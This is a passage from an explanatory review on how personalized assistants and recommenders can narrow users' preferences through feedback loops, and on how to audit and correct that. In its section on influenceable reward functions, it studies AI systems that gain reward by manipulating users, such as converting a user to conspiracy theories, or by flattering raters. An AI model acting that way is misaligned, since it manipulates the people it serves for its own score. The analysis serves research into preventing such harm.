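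Over the year, this diversity fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some increases in diversity may reflect users learning to do more with the models. When the researchers included ideas on all subjects, diversity fell for both models.

They then tested whether the trend changed direction abruptly when the website switched to a new version. On the main measure, it turned downward at all three switches they could test, with p below 0.05 each time. But the results for the last GPT-3.5 switch depended on the measure. Three alternative measures showed declines that could easily be chance (p = 0.15, 0.41 and 0.63), and another showed a rise (p = 0.06).

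A further analysis followed between 181 and 272 heavy users, depending on the measure, and controlled for user identity, date, language and conversation length. After updates, diversity fell on all six measures, but only two declines were significant (p = 0.035 and 0.030). The decline on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

These breaks are consistent with a feedback loop, but other explanations are possible. A better model may attract new users, or lead existing ones to bring different tasks to it. Following the same people rules out the first explanation but not the second. People may also have moved some kinds of work between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was missing from the website for about four months. The researchers argue that outside influences usually change gradually, while a version switch is sudden. But a news story or the start of a school term can change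 what people ask about within days, and three switches are too few to average out such coincidences.

Even if the new versions did narrow what people wrote, the models may not have learned to do so from users. A new model might give more uniform answers because its developers changed their instructions, and users responding to those answers would then write more uniform messages from the first day. That would be evidence that assistants influence people, but not that people's changed behaviour had entered the training data.

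WildChat users' conversations may not have contributed to the next version of GPT. The website accessed the models through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI says it doesn't train on API data by default. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and assume that WildChat resembles GPT use in general.

They call their results early-stage evidence and recommend randomized experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run. To test the fourth link, a company could train two copies of the next version, one with recent user data and one without, and randomly assign users to them. If only the first copy made users' messages more alike, the recent user data would be the likely cause.

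### When training on a model's own outputs is stable

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies what happens when a model's outputs become training data for its successors. It finds that the outcome depends largely on whether the model always gives the most likely answer or gives each answer about as often as it occurs in the data.

If a data set of photographs of female health workers is two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, a model that maximizes accuracy will label every new photograph "nurse". If adding these newly labelled photographs doubles the size of the data set, 83% of its photographs will be labelled "nurse". A model that labels a random two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" will be less accurate, but the share will stay at 67%.

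Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. If people add m new examples in each round and the model adds k, the total bias never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ

where δ is how far the first model's outputs can depart from the proportions in its training data, provided that this gap doesn't widen as the data grow. If the model supplies half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If it supplies 80%, the limit is 5δ. Without any new human examples there is no limit, which matches the case where a service learns only from its own accepted answers.

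Their experiments mostly fit this account. One used photographs of activities associated with women in the data, and 70% of the people in these photographs were women. The first model labelled 90% of them as women, so δ was about 20 percentage points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities associated with men, the share of people labelled as men rose in the same way. An image classifier whose first outputs were close to the true proportions drifted by less than one percentage point over a much longer run.

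The size of the change also depended on how the language model chose its words. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. When GPT-2 searched for the most probable continuation, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per output. This exceeded the formula's limit because the search method doesn't meet the formula's conditions. When the model sampled words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Fitting the model that used the search method much more closely to its training data lowered its final average to 0.8, but its text became less coherent and copied the training data more often.

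An assistant could keep the mix of styles in its data stable by sampling and still serve individual users badly. Suppose 20% of users want terse answers, the rest want warm ones, and the model can't tell which users are which. If it gives terse answers to a random 20% of requests, the share of terse answers in its data won't shrink. But users who want terse answers will get them only one time in five, and four out of five terse answers will go to people who wanted a warm one.

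The theory also assumes that the examples people add always come from the same source, unaffected by the model. Ruth's choices don't meet that condition if the assistant has changed them. The theory further assumes that users publish everything a model produces, but they select what they like, which could slow the drift or speed it up.

Qiu and colleagues cite research by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) on *model collapse*, in which models perform worse after training on data that other models generated. According to a literature review on HackerNoon, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that recommenders reinforce their estimates of mainstream preferences, which then become overrepresented in the data, while items that users rarely see are no longer considered.

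### An audit of one preference label

To find out whether a system has learned from choices it shaped, a team can trace a single label, such as "Ruth prefers warm answers", back to its source.

1. Find the event behind the label. It might be a click, a rating, an edit, a follow-up or simply the absence of a complaint. Write down the rule that turned the event into a preference.

2. Recover what Ruth saw, in order, including any draft she rejected. If the log contains only an answer she accepted, mark the label as an acceptance, because it doesn't record a comparison.

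3. Recover what she could have seen. List the drafts that the system wrote but filtered out, and the probability that it would have shown each one.

4. Identify everything that shaped those drafts. This includes the model version, the developer's instructions, Ruth's own instructions, her memory notes and any personal adjustment.

5. Trace each note or estimate back to the events that produced it, and repeat the earlier steps for those. Stop at an explicit instruction from Ruth, a choice from before personalization began or a choice between randomly selected options. If the trail never reaches one of these, the label may rest entirely on the system's earlier guesses.

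6. Check whether the event could have contradicted the label. If every option was equally warm, the label shouldn't count as evidence about warmth.

7. Follow the label forward. Find which training runs used it, how much weight it had and whether it changed Ruth's model or everyone's. Then refit the model without the labels that failed the previous check, and see how far its estimate of her moves.

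8. Repeat the audit on random samples of labels from typical and unusual users. Compare how often labels fail in each group, and count the users who are missing because they opted out, left or stopped giving feedback.

Some of these steps conflict with privacy protections like Anthropic's, which separate ratings from the rest of a user's history. A team can instead audit data from volunteers who agree to have their ratings linked to their histories, though volunteers may differ from other users.

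Suppose the log from Ruth's first month contains 40 warm answers she accepted, four choices between two warm drafts and two requests for something shorter. A system that records only the winning answers will count 44 labels in favour of warmth. The audit would remove the 40 acceptances, since she had nothing to compare those answers with. It would also show that she chose the less warm draft all four times, so those labels count against warmth. She would do that by chance about 6% of the time if she had no preference, so the team should offer her more comparisons, this time including a terse draft, before relying on these labels.

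## Deciding whether a convergence is a harm

An audit can show that a system learned from choices it had shaped, but not whether anyone is worse off. If Ruth now picks warm lists because of the assistant, the team still has to decide whether that needs correcting.

### Why growing alike can be good

People become more alike when they all discover something better, as users did in the simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar. Ruth may have asked for terse arguments only because older software padded its answers. If she finds that a well-organized list helps her see the flaws in a plan sooner, returning her to terse answers would make her worse off. Even if a system served everyone perfectly, people with similar tastes would make similar choices.

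Some users also lose little from convergence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often work out their preferences while choosing, and that making a choice changes preferences most when they were weak or uncertain. They call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable" and point out that schools and public-health programmes deliberately change what people want. If Ruth had never thought much about tone, she lost little from a nudge toward warmth.

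### Why it can be bad even if nobody complains

If most users gain a little from a common style and Ruth loses a lot, average satisfaction may still rise and hide her loss. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, losses of utility were unequal.

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, raises a problem that remains even if Ruth says she is satisfied. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If satisfying preferences is all that matters, withholding the grapes does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor reason to withhold them. Elster calls preferences that people adjust to their possibilities in this way *adaptive preferences*. On his account, as *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, people adjust them unknowingly, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of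 reach. If Ruth stops liking terse arguments because the assistant hardly ever writes them, her new taste can't justify how rarely it writes them.

People can also change their desires deliberately, which philosophers call character planning. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. Ruth's preferences would be incoherent if she still wanted to hear about flaws first but had come to prefer answers that put them last. Adaptive preferences may still deserve some weight. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would disregard them entirely.

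Another objection is that the assistant undermines Ruth's autonomy. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, says that everyone at least suspects that nudging offends against autonomy, but that it has been hard to say why. Outside influence alone can't be the reason. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is raining, looks, and changes her mind with her autonomy intact. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical dialogue, which can change people's views while leaving them autonomous. An assistant that shows Ruth both a terse answer and a warm one is closer to dialogue than one that only ever shows her warm answers, because she can compare the two and judge for herself.

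*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, counts a value judgment as distorted when the AI changes a user's sense of right or wrong in ways that don't reflect her authentic values. One example is a confident moral verdict from the AI that she adopts without thinking it over. Reviewers can look for such a verdict in a single conversation, but they would have much more trouble finding when a year of warm answers changed Ruth's taste, because no single answer changed it.

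John Stuart Mill thought that variety benefits society. In *On Liberty*, he argues that people are fallible and that most of their truths are half-truths, so unity of opinion is desirable only if it results from "the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions". He applies the same reasoning to "experiments of living" in the chapter *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*. He argues that people should be free to try different ways of life, short of injuring others, because this shows everyone what those ways of life are worth.

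If Ruth's habit of asking for objections first saves her from bad plans, her colleagues can see that and copy it, but they can't learn from it once nobody works that way. How much this matters depends on what is converging. Society loses little if bulleted lists replace paragraphs, but it could lose a lot if people stop hearing disagreement. Mill's argument also gives no reason to object when people freely compare both styles and end up agreeing.

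### Satisfaction after the change proves little

If the assistant has changed Ruth's taste, it has also changed the standard by which she judges its answers, so asking her whether she is happy with them would not settle whether the convergence is a harm.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, examines this problem for governments that nudge citizens by changing how they present options. Under a well-known test, a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to remain child-free. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, although it pushed him toward something he didn't want and changed his values.

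Asking both before and after can fail too. Suppose someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, these values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet he would have been much better off without it. Pettigrew solves this by judging each possible life by a weighted average of the values he would hold at different times in it. If his present self counts three times as much as his future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Remaining child-free scores 120, because his values wouldn't change. A nudge is legitimate if its outcome scores higher on such averages both before and after.

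Suppose that in her first week Ruth values a year of terse answers at 10 and a year of warm ones at 4. If the assistant changes her taste so that she values the warm year at 8, that year scores ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5, and the change fails the test. If it instead makes her value the warm year at 40, that year scores 13 and the change passes. The test can therefore favour a system that changes her more. It also assumes that a point means the same to Ruth before and after the change. This can't be checked from her choices, because the Bradley–Terry model recovers only differences between scores at one time.

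### Which tastes should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards for judging an AI system that can change what its user wants. Three of them differ only in whether they use the user's tastes at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

In the main example, Bob's AI can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob initially gives 10 points to each round of being left alone and −100 to each round of conspiracy theories. Once he believes them, he gives 100 to each further round of them. Over three rounds, leaving him alone scores 30 whether the rounds are judged by his initial tastes, his tastes at each moment, or his final tastes. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −300 by his initial tastes, −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by his tastes at each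 moment, and 300 by his final tastes. Under the last two standards, the AI therefore scores higher by converting him.

Judging the AI by a user's initial tastes also has problems, even though it seems safe. If Bob were already a believer at the start, the AI would work to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind and objected. Updating the model of his tastes wouldn't necessarily help, because a believer would ask for more of the same. This standard can also reward the AI for changing someone's tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. If the AI is judged by his initial ambition, it should push him into poetry and keep him there.

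Existing systems approximate some of these standards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time roughly follow the tastes users have at each moment. Ordinary training on human feedback comes closer to following final tastes, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

The other standards have weaknesses too. One uses the tastes a person would have had without the AI, but this rules out any improvement the AI could bring. Another also requires the AI to leave those tastes unchanged, which may prevent it from doing much. Looking only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people but still rewards clickbait. Choosing a single "correct" set of tastes requires someone to decide which tastes are correct.

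In their own proposal, Carroll and colleagues accept a policy only if the user would rate it at least as highly as having no AI, whichever tastes they came to have. They then rule out any remaining policy if another would be better according to one of those tastes and no worse according to the rest. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes. They acknowledge that this test is often too cautious.

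### Ruth's year, told three ways

Suppose Ruth has used the assistant for a year and now accepts warm lists almost every time. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- She learned to like them. The assistant often gave her good terse answers as well, and over time she found the lists more useful.
- She gave up asking. She would still prefer a terse argument, but requesting one every time became tedious.
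- She forgot. Terse answers hardly ever appeared, her taste drifted, and she no longer remembers wanting them.

The table shows whether a year of mostly warm answers is acceptable by each standard.

| Tastes that count | She learned | She gave up | She forgot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | No | No | No |
| At each moment | Yes, if later enjoyment outweighs early dislike | No | Yes, if later enjoyment outweighs early dislike |
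| Final | Yes | No | Yes |

If she gave up asking, the year fails all three standards because her taste never changed. This is the easiest case for correction, although a log of accepted answers would look the same in all three cases.

None of the standards distinguishes learning from forgetting, because Ruth's taste goes from terse to warm in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so any formula that uses only those numbers must give the same result for both, even though many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories.

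It might help to look at Ruth's goals instead of her taste in style. If she always wanted to find flaws quickly and learned that lists help, her beliefs about lists changed but her goal didn't, and the year was acceptable by that goal. Carroll and colleagues think changes in belief generally shouldn't count as changes in what a person wants, but they warn that current methods for learning preferences mix the two.

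The standard based on every possible taste depends heavily on what "no AI" means. In her first week, Ruth would probably have preferred warm lists to no assistant, so the forgotten year could pass the standard. It would fail if the comparison were an assistant that offered her a full range of styles.

### Questions that separate the cases

Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions for acceptable influence. The user's immediate wants, goals and deeper values shouldn't come into lasting conflict, and she should endorse the result when she looks back. The shift should stay within limits, measured against a baseline. The assistant shouldn't add to her factual errors, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. A team can turn much of this into questions to investigate in Ruth's case.

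| Question | She learned | She gave up | She forgot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she see good terse answers before her choices changed? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Does she still choose lists without the assistant? | Yes | No | Yes, at least at first |
| Would she endorse the change if she knew its cause? | Probably | No | Uncertain |
| Who bears the loss? | Possibly later users like her | Ruth | Possibly Ruth, and later users like her |

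The answers Ruth saw are the best evidence for distinguishing learning from forgetting, provided the service logged them. One terse answer in March hardly counts as seeing an alternative, especially if it was badly written. The team should also check what she believed. If she stopped asking for another style because she thought the assistant couldn't write any other way, correcting that mistake may be enough to get her to ask again.

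A pause in personalization can show whether Ruth only gave up asking for terse answers, but a lasting change isn't necessarily good, because bad habits last too. If she forgot about terse answers, the team can offer them again for a few weeks. However, a month of terse answers could change her taste just as a year of warm ones did, so this isn't a neutral test. Giving her both styles equally often, in random order, at least avoids favouring either.

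To find out whether Ruth endorses the change, the team could tell her that she chose the less warm draft every time in her first month and that the service never offered her a terse one. Pettigrew recommends asking people whether they are glad someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of their choice. Ruth might like her lists and still resent how she came to like them. Before any change, the team should also ask new users, for example, whether they would mind if a year with the assistant altered the kind of answer they like. The answers may not settle whether the change is a harm. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that people making life-changing decisions might be happy with their choice either way. A change in writing style is much smaller, but Ruth might also be happy either way.

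The team should also look for losses to people other than Ruth. If a convergence strengthens shrinkage, the next person who wants terse arguments will have a worse first week with the model, even if every current user freely chose to change. The team can protect that person without trying to reverse anyone's change in taste.

The team can also check whether Ruth's new taste serves the goals she still has. If she wants to catch errors early and now misses more of them, the change has hurt her by her own current standards. The team can conclude this without deciding whether her earlier or later self is right.

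### Where people still disagree

People disagree most about what to do if Ruth forgot and is content. Someone who thinks only a person's present judgment counts will leave her alone. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes, by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference the system induced isn't the same as flourishing. It considers whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in how the system is run. On this view, the service failed Ruth by withholding an option, whether or not warm lists are bad for her. Both sides could accept offering her terse answers again and letting her ignore them.

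Some economists think that people's welfare can be compared even when their tastes change. *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, which uses "adaptive" in a different sense from Elster's, considers sequences of changes that are each an improvement by the person's tastes at the time. If such sequences never lead back to where they started, a single fixed scale can rank the outcomes. By this reasoning, Ruth's move to lists was an improvement if she preferred each step when she took it, but not if she accepted warmer answers only because nothing else was on offer.

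The right baseline is also disputed. Kanwal and Tran would limit how far an assistant moves someone from where she would otherwise have been, which developers could enforce with a penalty during training. But they leave the size of the limit open, and they think the baseline should depend on the setting. For a tutoring system, it might be a human tutor. They also warn that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, because protecting her agency may then require changing what she wants. Others will see that as paternalism, particularly when a company decides which wants need changing.

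People who accept Mill's argument can still disagree about convergence that every user has freely chosen. The loss of variety might still hurt society, but a company that tried to prevent it would give people answers they like less for the benefit of others. Mill defended people's freedom to be unusual, which is a reason to keep uncommon styles easy to find, but not to impose them on anyone.

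## Methods for interrupting the loop

If a team decides to correct the change in Ruth, it can adjust the model's assumptions about her, what she sees, what the service records, or how the next model is trained on those records. Recommender companies have tested some of these remedies on very large numbers of users. Tests on language models are fewer, and most are small or simulated.

### A prior that leaves room for unusual users

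The bell-curve prior in the one-dimensional model removes the same share of everyone's distance from the average. A heavier-tailed prior assigns more probability to extreme tastes, so it removes a smaller share of extreme users' distance, but it doesn't necessarily help Ruth. The table compares the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution of the same variance (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), for users whose observations average exactly to their true position.

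| True position | Estimate with bell curve | Estimate with heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Ruth) | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 3.54 |

At equal variance, the heavier-tailed distribution also puts more people near the middle. This creates a stronger pull toward the middle, and Ruth isn't far enough out to avoid it. A team should therefore fit the shape of the prior to its own users and check the effect at the positions it cares about.

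A prior with several groups can help Ruth more. Suppose 90% of users cluster around 0 and 10% around 2, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. A single bell curve fitted to all users gives an estimate for Ruth of about 1.26, while a prior with both groups gives about 1.60. But for someone at 1, who fits neither group, the estimate drops from 0.67 with the single curve to 0.49 with the two groups. The groups may also drift apart, as in the earlier example with centres at −2 and +2.

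The choice of groups matters too. Shen and colleagues derived their styles from the PRISM survey, and their training users included 326 who wanted an impersonal tone, 254 who wanted a warm one, 127 who wanted concise answers and 75 who wanted thorough ones. They excluded 198 people who had asked for sources or verification. That was reasonable for training a set of styles, but a prior built from those four groups would leave out a fairly common preference. Puech and colleagues' method uses a richer prior, but they tested it on simulated students.

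The team also has to protect the prior from the loop. It can ask new users to choose between a few varied answers before they see anything personalized, estimate the average and variance from those choices alone, and update the prior only from later newcomers. Like the fixed prior in the earlier drift example, this slows the drift without stopping it. Akbulut and colleagues surveyed participants before their first conversation, which shows that the timing is practical, but they used the survey to personalize answers, not to estimate a prior. The main weakness is that many newcomers will already have used another company's assistant.

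### Drafts that differ on purpose

Even with a better prior, the system can't learn what a user thinks of answers it never shows her. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who ask a chatbot for help with a loss. Some want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the first kind, collecting more comparisons between its answers won't reveal who prefers it.

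In the study that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, researchers had people in five countries choose between answers written to reflect different values, then checked what 21 language models wrote for the same everyday requests. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one reflected "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, in 30%. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help.

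A short instruction to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. Models trained with four standard methods then learned all the tested values better from these answers than from independently written ones, even when the independent answers came from 21 different models. This is the strongest evidence that any of these remedies works on language models, although GPT-4o judged which values the answers reflected.

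Varied drafts may not be enough to make personalization work. Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from personal terms on Community Alignment, even though its drafts were varied. Asking for diverse values may also produce four equally warm answers. For Ruth, the instruction has to specify the difference, for example by requesting one encouraging list and one short answer that opens with the biggest flaw. Most users will then sometimes have to read a draft they don't want.

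### A small randomized share

Even when the drafts vary, a ranking model may filter out the terse one before Ruth sees it. For a small share of requests, the team can randomize which drafts appear and in what order.

Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, tested something similar on Facebook Watch, a video service. About 6% of the videos they showed some users came from creators those users had not watched before. They divided users into four groups by whether a user saw these videos and whether the user's recommender had trained on data from them. They removed other data from the training set of the model that used this data, so that both models trained on the same amount.

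| Compared with neither | Engagement | Strong connections to creators |
|---|---|---|
| Saw exploratory videos, model did not train on the data | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Saw none, model trained on the data | +0.28% | No clear change |
| Both | No clear change | +3.50% |

A "strong connection" means that a user engaged with the same creator several times within a set period. Exploration reduced engagement somewhat when the model learned nothing from it, but not when the model did learn. A team that shows Ruth varied drafts but leaves her choices out of training may therefore lose some engagement without getting most of the benefit. The system filtered out low-quality creators and gradually favoured those each user responded to, so the videos weren't a purely random sample. The study also didn't report results for users with unusual tastes.

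An assistant has far fewer chances to explore than a video feed does. If Ruth gets about 45 answers a month and the team randomizes 5% of them, she will see about two randomized choices a month, or nine in four months. Concentrating the randomization in her first days makes more sense, as does showing her pairs of drafts so that she can ignore the one she dislikes. The team should also leave out requests where an unsuitable tone could hurt someone, although it will then learn nothing about preferences in those cases.

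*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) simulates early exploration for a health coach built on a language model. A small reward for learning about the user in the first two turns raised the share of goals reached from 93.5% to 97%. The coach also settled on a type of user sooner, but the reported accuracy of those guesses was at most 7.5%, so it can't have improved mainly by understanding people better.

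A service could also let users control exploration themselves, with a setting for how often Ruth sees an alternative draft and a button that requests a different style. This respects her wishes better than random tests do, but it won't help people who have stopped asking or don't know what they are missing. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* examines what people do without such controls. Of 100 platform users surveyed, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what other people saw. The researchers then trained a small language model to recommend books and simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books also added niche ones. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, with little loss of accuracy overall. This shows that extra data about minority tastes can help, but Ruth shouldn't have to depend on other people's goodwill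 to supply it.

### Weighting choices by exposure

Suppose the team has a log of comparisons between a terse draft and a warm one. The service put the terse draft first only 10% of the time. Ruth picks it 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The raw share of terse choices is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%

which makes her look almost indifferent. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this by dividing the probability of each exposure under a fair comparison by its actual probability (the *propensity*).

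| Position of the terse draft | Share of comparisons | Terse choices | Weight of each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 80% | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Second | 90% | 50% | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 |

Each position now counts for half the total, so the balanced share is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this raises the terse draft's lead from 0.12 to 0.62, which could easily change what the assistant writes for her.

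The correction adds noise because a few comparisons supply half of the estimate. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that, in general, small exposure probabilities produce large weights that can dominate the result. With 100 of Ruth's comparisons, the standard errors are roughly as follows.

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
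|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 53% | 5 points |
| Weighted sum divided by 100 | 65% | 13 points |
| Weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights | About 65% | 7 points |
| Average of the rates for the two positions | 65% | 7 points |
| Average of the rates when each draft comes first half the time | 65% | 4.5 points |

The team would need about 230 of the unbalanced comparisons to match the precision of 100 balanced ones. Capping the weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. If the team capped the weights at 2 and divided by their sum, the estimate would be about 59%. It is usually better to randomize the order from the start and use weights for data the team already has.

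Averaging within positions is a simple form of stratification, which Jadidinejad and colleagues recommend when a recommender's exposure probabilities are estimates. They group choices with similar probabilities instead of weighting each choice separately. On two datasets that included randomized exposure, the resulting rankings of competing recommenders were 14% and 40% closer to the randomized result than those from standard evaluation.

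Weighting can't help with options the service never showed. Their probability of being shown is zero, so the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there is no user choice to multiply it by. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) warns against a related mistake, treating items that users never saw as items they didn't want.

Weighting also cannot undo a change of taste. If after a year Ruth picks the terse draft 50% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, the balanced share is 35%. This correctly describes what she would choose now if each draft came first equally often. The team cannot tell from this figure whether the assistant caused the drop from 65%, or whether they should try to reverse it.

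### Weights on language models

A language model can phrase the same terse answer in many ways, so the probability of any exact text is tiny and weights based on it are unstable. A team can avoid this by having a separate step choose the style at random, with known probabilities, before the model writes. The team then only has to log the probability of the chosen style, both drafts, their order and any filtering.

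Ozolcer and Bae's health coach comes close to this design. One part of the system decided whether to use a tool, such as a web search, and whether to answer concisely or in detail, while the language model itself stayed fixed. The researchers weighted 280 ratings from seven students to estimate how other rules would have performed. Always using a tool had the highest estimated total value, but it lowered both task performance and satisfaction for people with low health literacy and high self-confidence. The overall ranking is also doubtful, because never using a tool scored higher on both components of that total when they were reported separately. The seven students were divided into four types, so some types may include only one student. The researchers also had to reconstruct the exposure probabilities afterwards, which they could have avoided by making the choices at random with known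 probabilities.

As training changes a language model, its answers stop resembling the ones in the comparisons originally used to train the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses this by training the reward model with more weight on comparisons of answers that the current language model would be likely to write. On a summarization task, the share of summaries that beat a reference rose from 63% to 74%, with another reward model used in place of human judges.

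This is weak evidence that weighting would help Ruth. To control the noise, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. In a separate comparison, standard training won 60% of the time and the full method won 72%, but standard training with only a new limit on how far the model could move at each stage won 68%. The weights also favor the wrong comparisons for Ruth. If the current assistant mostly writes warm answers, Ackermann and colleagues' method gives more weight to comparisons between warm answers. Neither study tests whether balancing exposure can recover an unusual user's preferences from an assistant's logs.

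### Breaking the loop during training

When a recommender keeps retraining, the probability that a user sees a given item changes with every update. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) present CAFL, a correction for these changes. It weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the recommender, given its previous estimate of the user, would have recommended that item. Because the system made the recommendation, its operator can compute this probability instead of estimating it.

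Ordinary weighting fails if a service never recommends the same film twice, because the probability of recommending a film drops to zero after the first time. CAFL handles this by using the user's earlier rating of the film. This requires that every film had some chance of reaching every user at some point, and that each user's response to a film stays the same over time. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding time to the model when tastes change, but they don't test this in their experiments.

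In simulations, CAFL predicted ratings better than uncorrected training did. On one benchmark, the mean squared error was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction for feedback and 1.82 with CAFL. In most of the main tests, a model trained on ratings of randomly chosen items did better than CAFL.

The results on homogenization were mixed. Krauth and colleagues compared ordinary retraining with a control system that made normal recommendations but learned from randomly chosen items, so its recommendations couldn't affect its training data. In a simulation based on film ratings, ordinary retraining made users' recommendations overlap more than the control did, and CAFL reduced the overlap. In a simulation based on the one by Chaney and colleagues, both the control and CAFL produced more overlap than ordinary retraining. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback doesn't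 always cause homogenization, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more.

A team should therefore run the same control, training a copy of the model on randomized choices, before choosing a remedy. If that copy makes users just as alike, reweighting the logs is unlikely to help. The cause may be shared features that can't represent some tastes, or a base model with one strong default style.

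*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses how much data from outside the loop is enough. If each new training set contains 10% data from a fixed source that the model doesn't influence and 90% text from the latest model, the model's distance from that source shrinks by 10% each round and halves in about seven rounds. If the team instead adds the same mixture to a pool that keeps all earlier text, the distance halves only when the number of rounds has grown about a thousandfold. Keeping all of Ruth's past choices protected her in the earlier drift example, but keeping old answers that the model wrote and she merely accepted does not.

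Hardt also shows how to measure the strength of the feedback from two successive updates. In the fixed-taste example, the estimate of Ruth went from 0 to 0.84 and then to 1.075. The second change was 28% of the first. Dividing 0.28 by 0.7, the fraction that remains after shrinkage, gives 0.4, which is the weight *a* of the model's last estimate in her behaviour. With *a* known, the team can calculate that her taste is at 2. This works only if her taste and the model's influence stay constant between updates, and only while the estimate is still changing. If the loop has settled, the team would have to reset the estimates for a random sample of users and track how they recover. One person's clicks would be too random for a reliable result, so the calculation needs many similar users.

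Hardt proves that if the model's influence is equally strong on every option, retraining can recover the order of a user's preferences even when that influence is far stronger than the preferences. If the influence varies, the order can be wrong. Suppose Ruth values a terse answer at 0.5 and a warm one at 0.4, and her response to each is that value plus a share of the model's own score, 20% for the terse answer and 60% for the warm one. The scores settle at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.4/0.4 = 1, so the model ranks the warm answer first although Ruth prefers the terse one. An assistant that presents its default style more prominently could easily make this error. The results are mathematical, without experiments.

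### Penalizing changes in taste

None of these corrections gives a system an incentive to leave Ruth's tastes unchanged. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change people's preferences before deploying it. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to estimate what each user will want next, then use it to simulate how the same users would respond to the new recommender.

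One training method scores each choice by the user's current tastes, her initial tastes, and the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations, called natural shifts. Suppose an assistant could give Ruth warm answers until she valued them at 12, although they score only 4 by her initial tastes and 4 by her natural ones. Terse answers score 10 by all three standards. Counting only her current tastes favors the warm answers, 12 to 10, but adding up all three scores favors the terse ones, 30 to 20.

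In the simulation, the penalty protected users' initial tastes but lowered engagement. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current tastes and −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21, so engagement fell by about 30%. When the researchers trained with a learned model of the users instead of the true rules, the penalty lowered engagement by 14% and still protected users' initial tastes.

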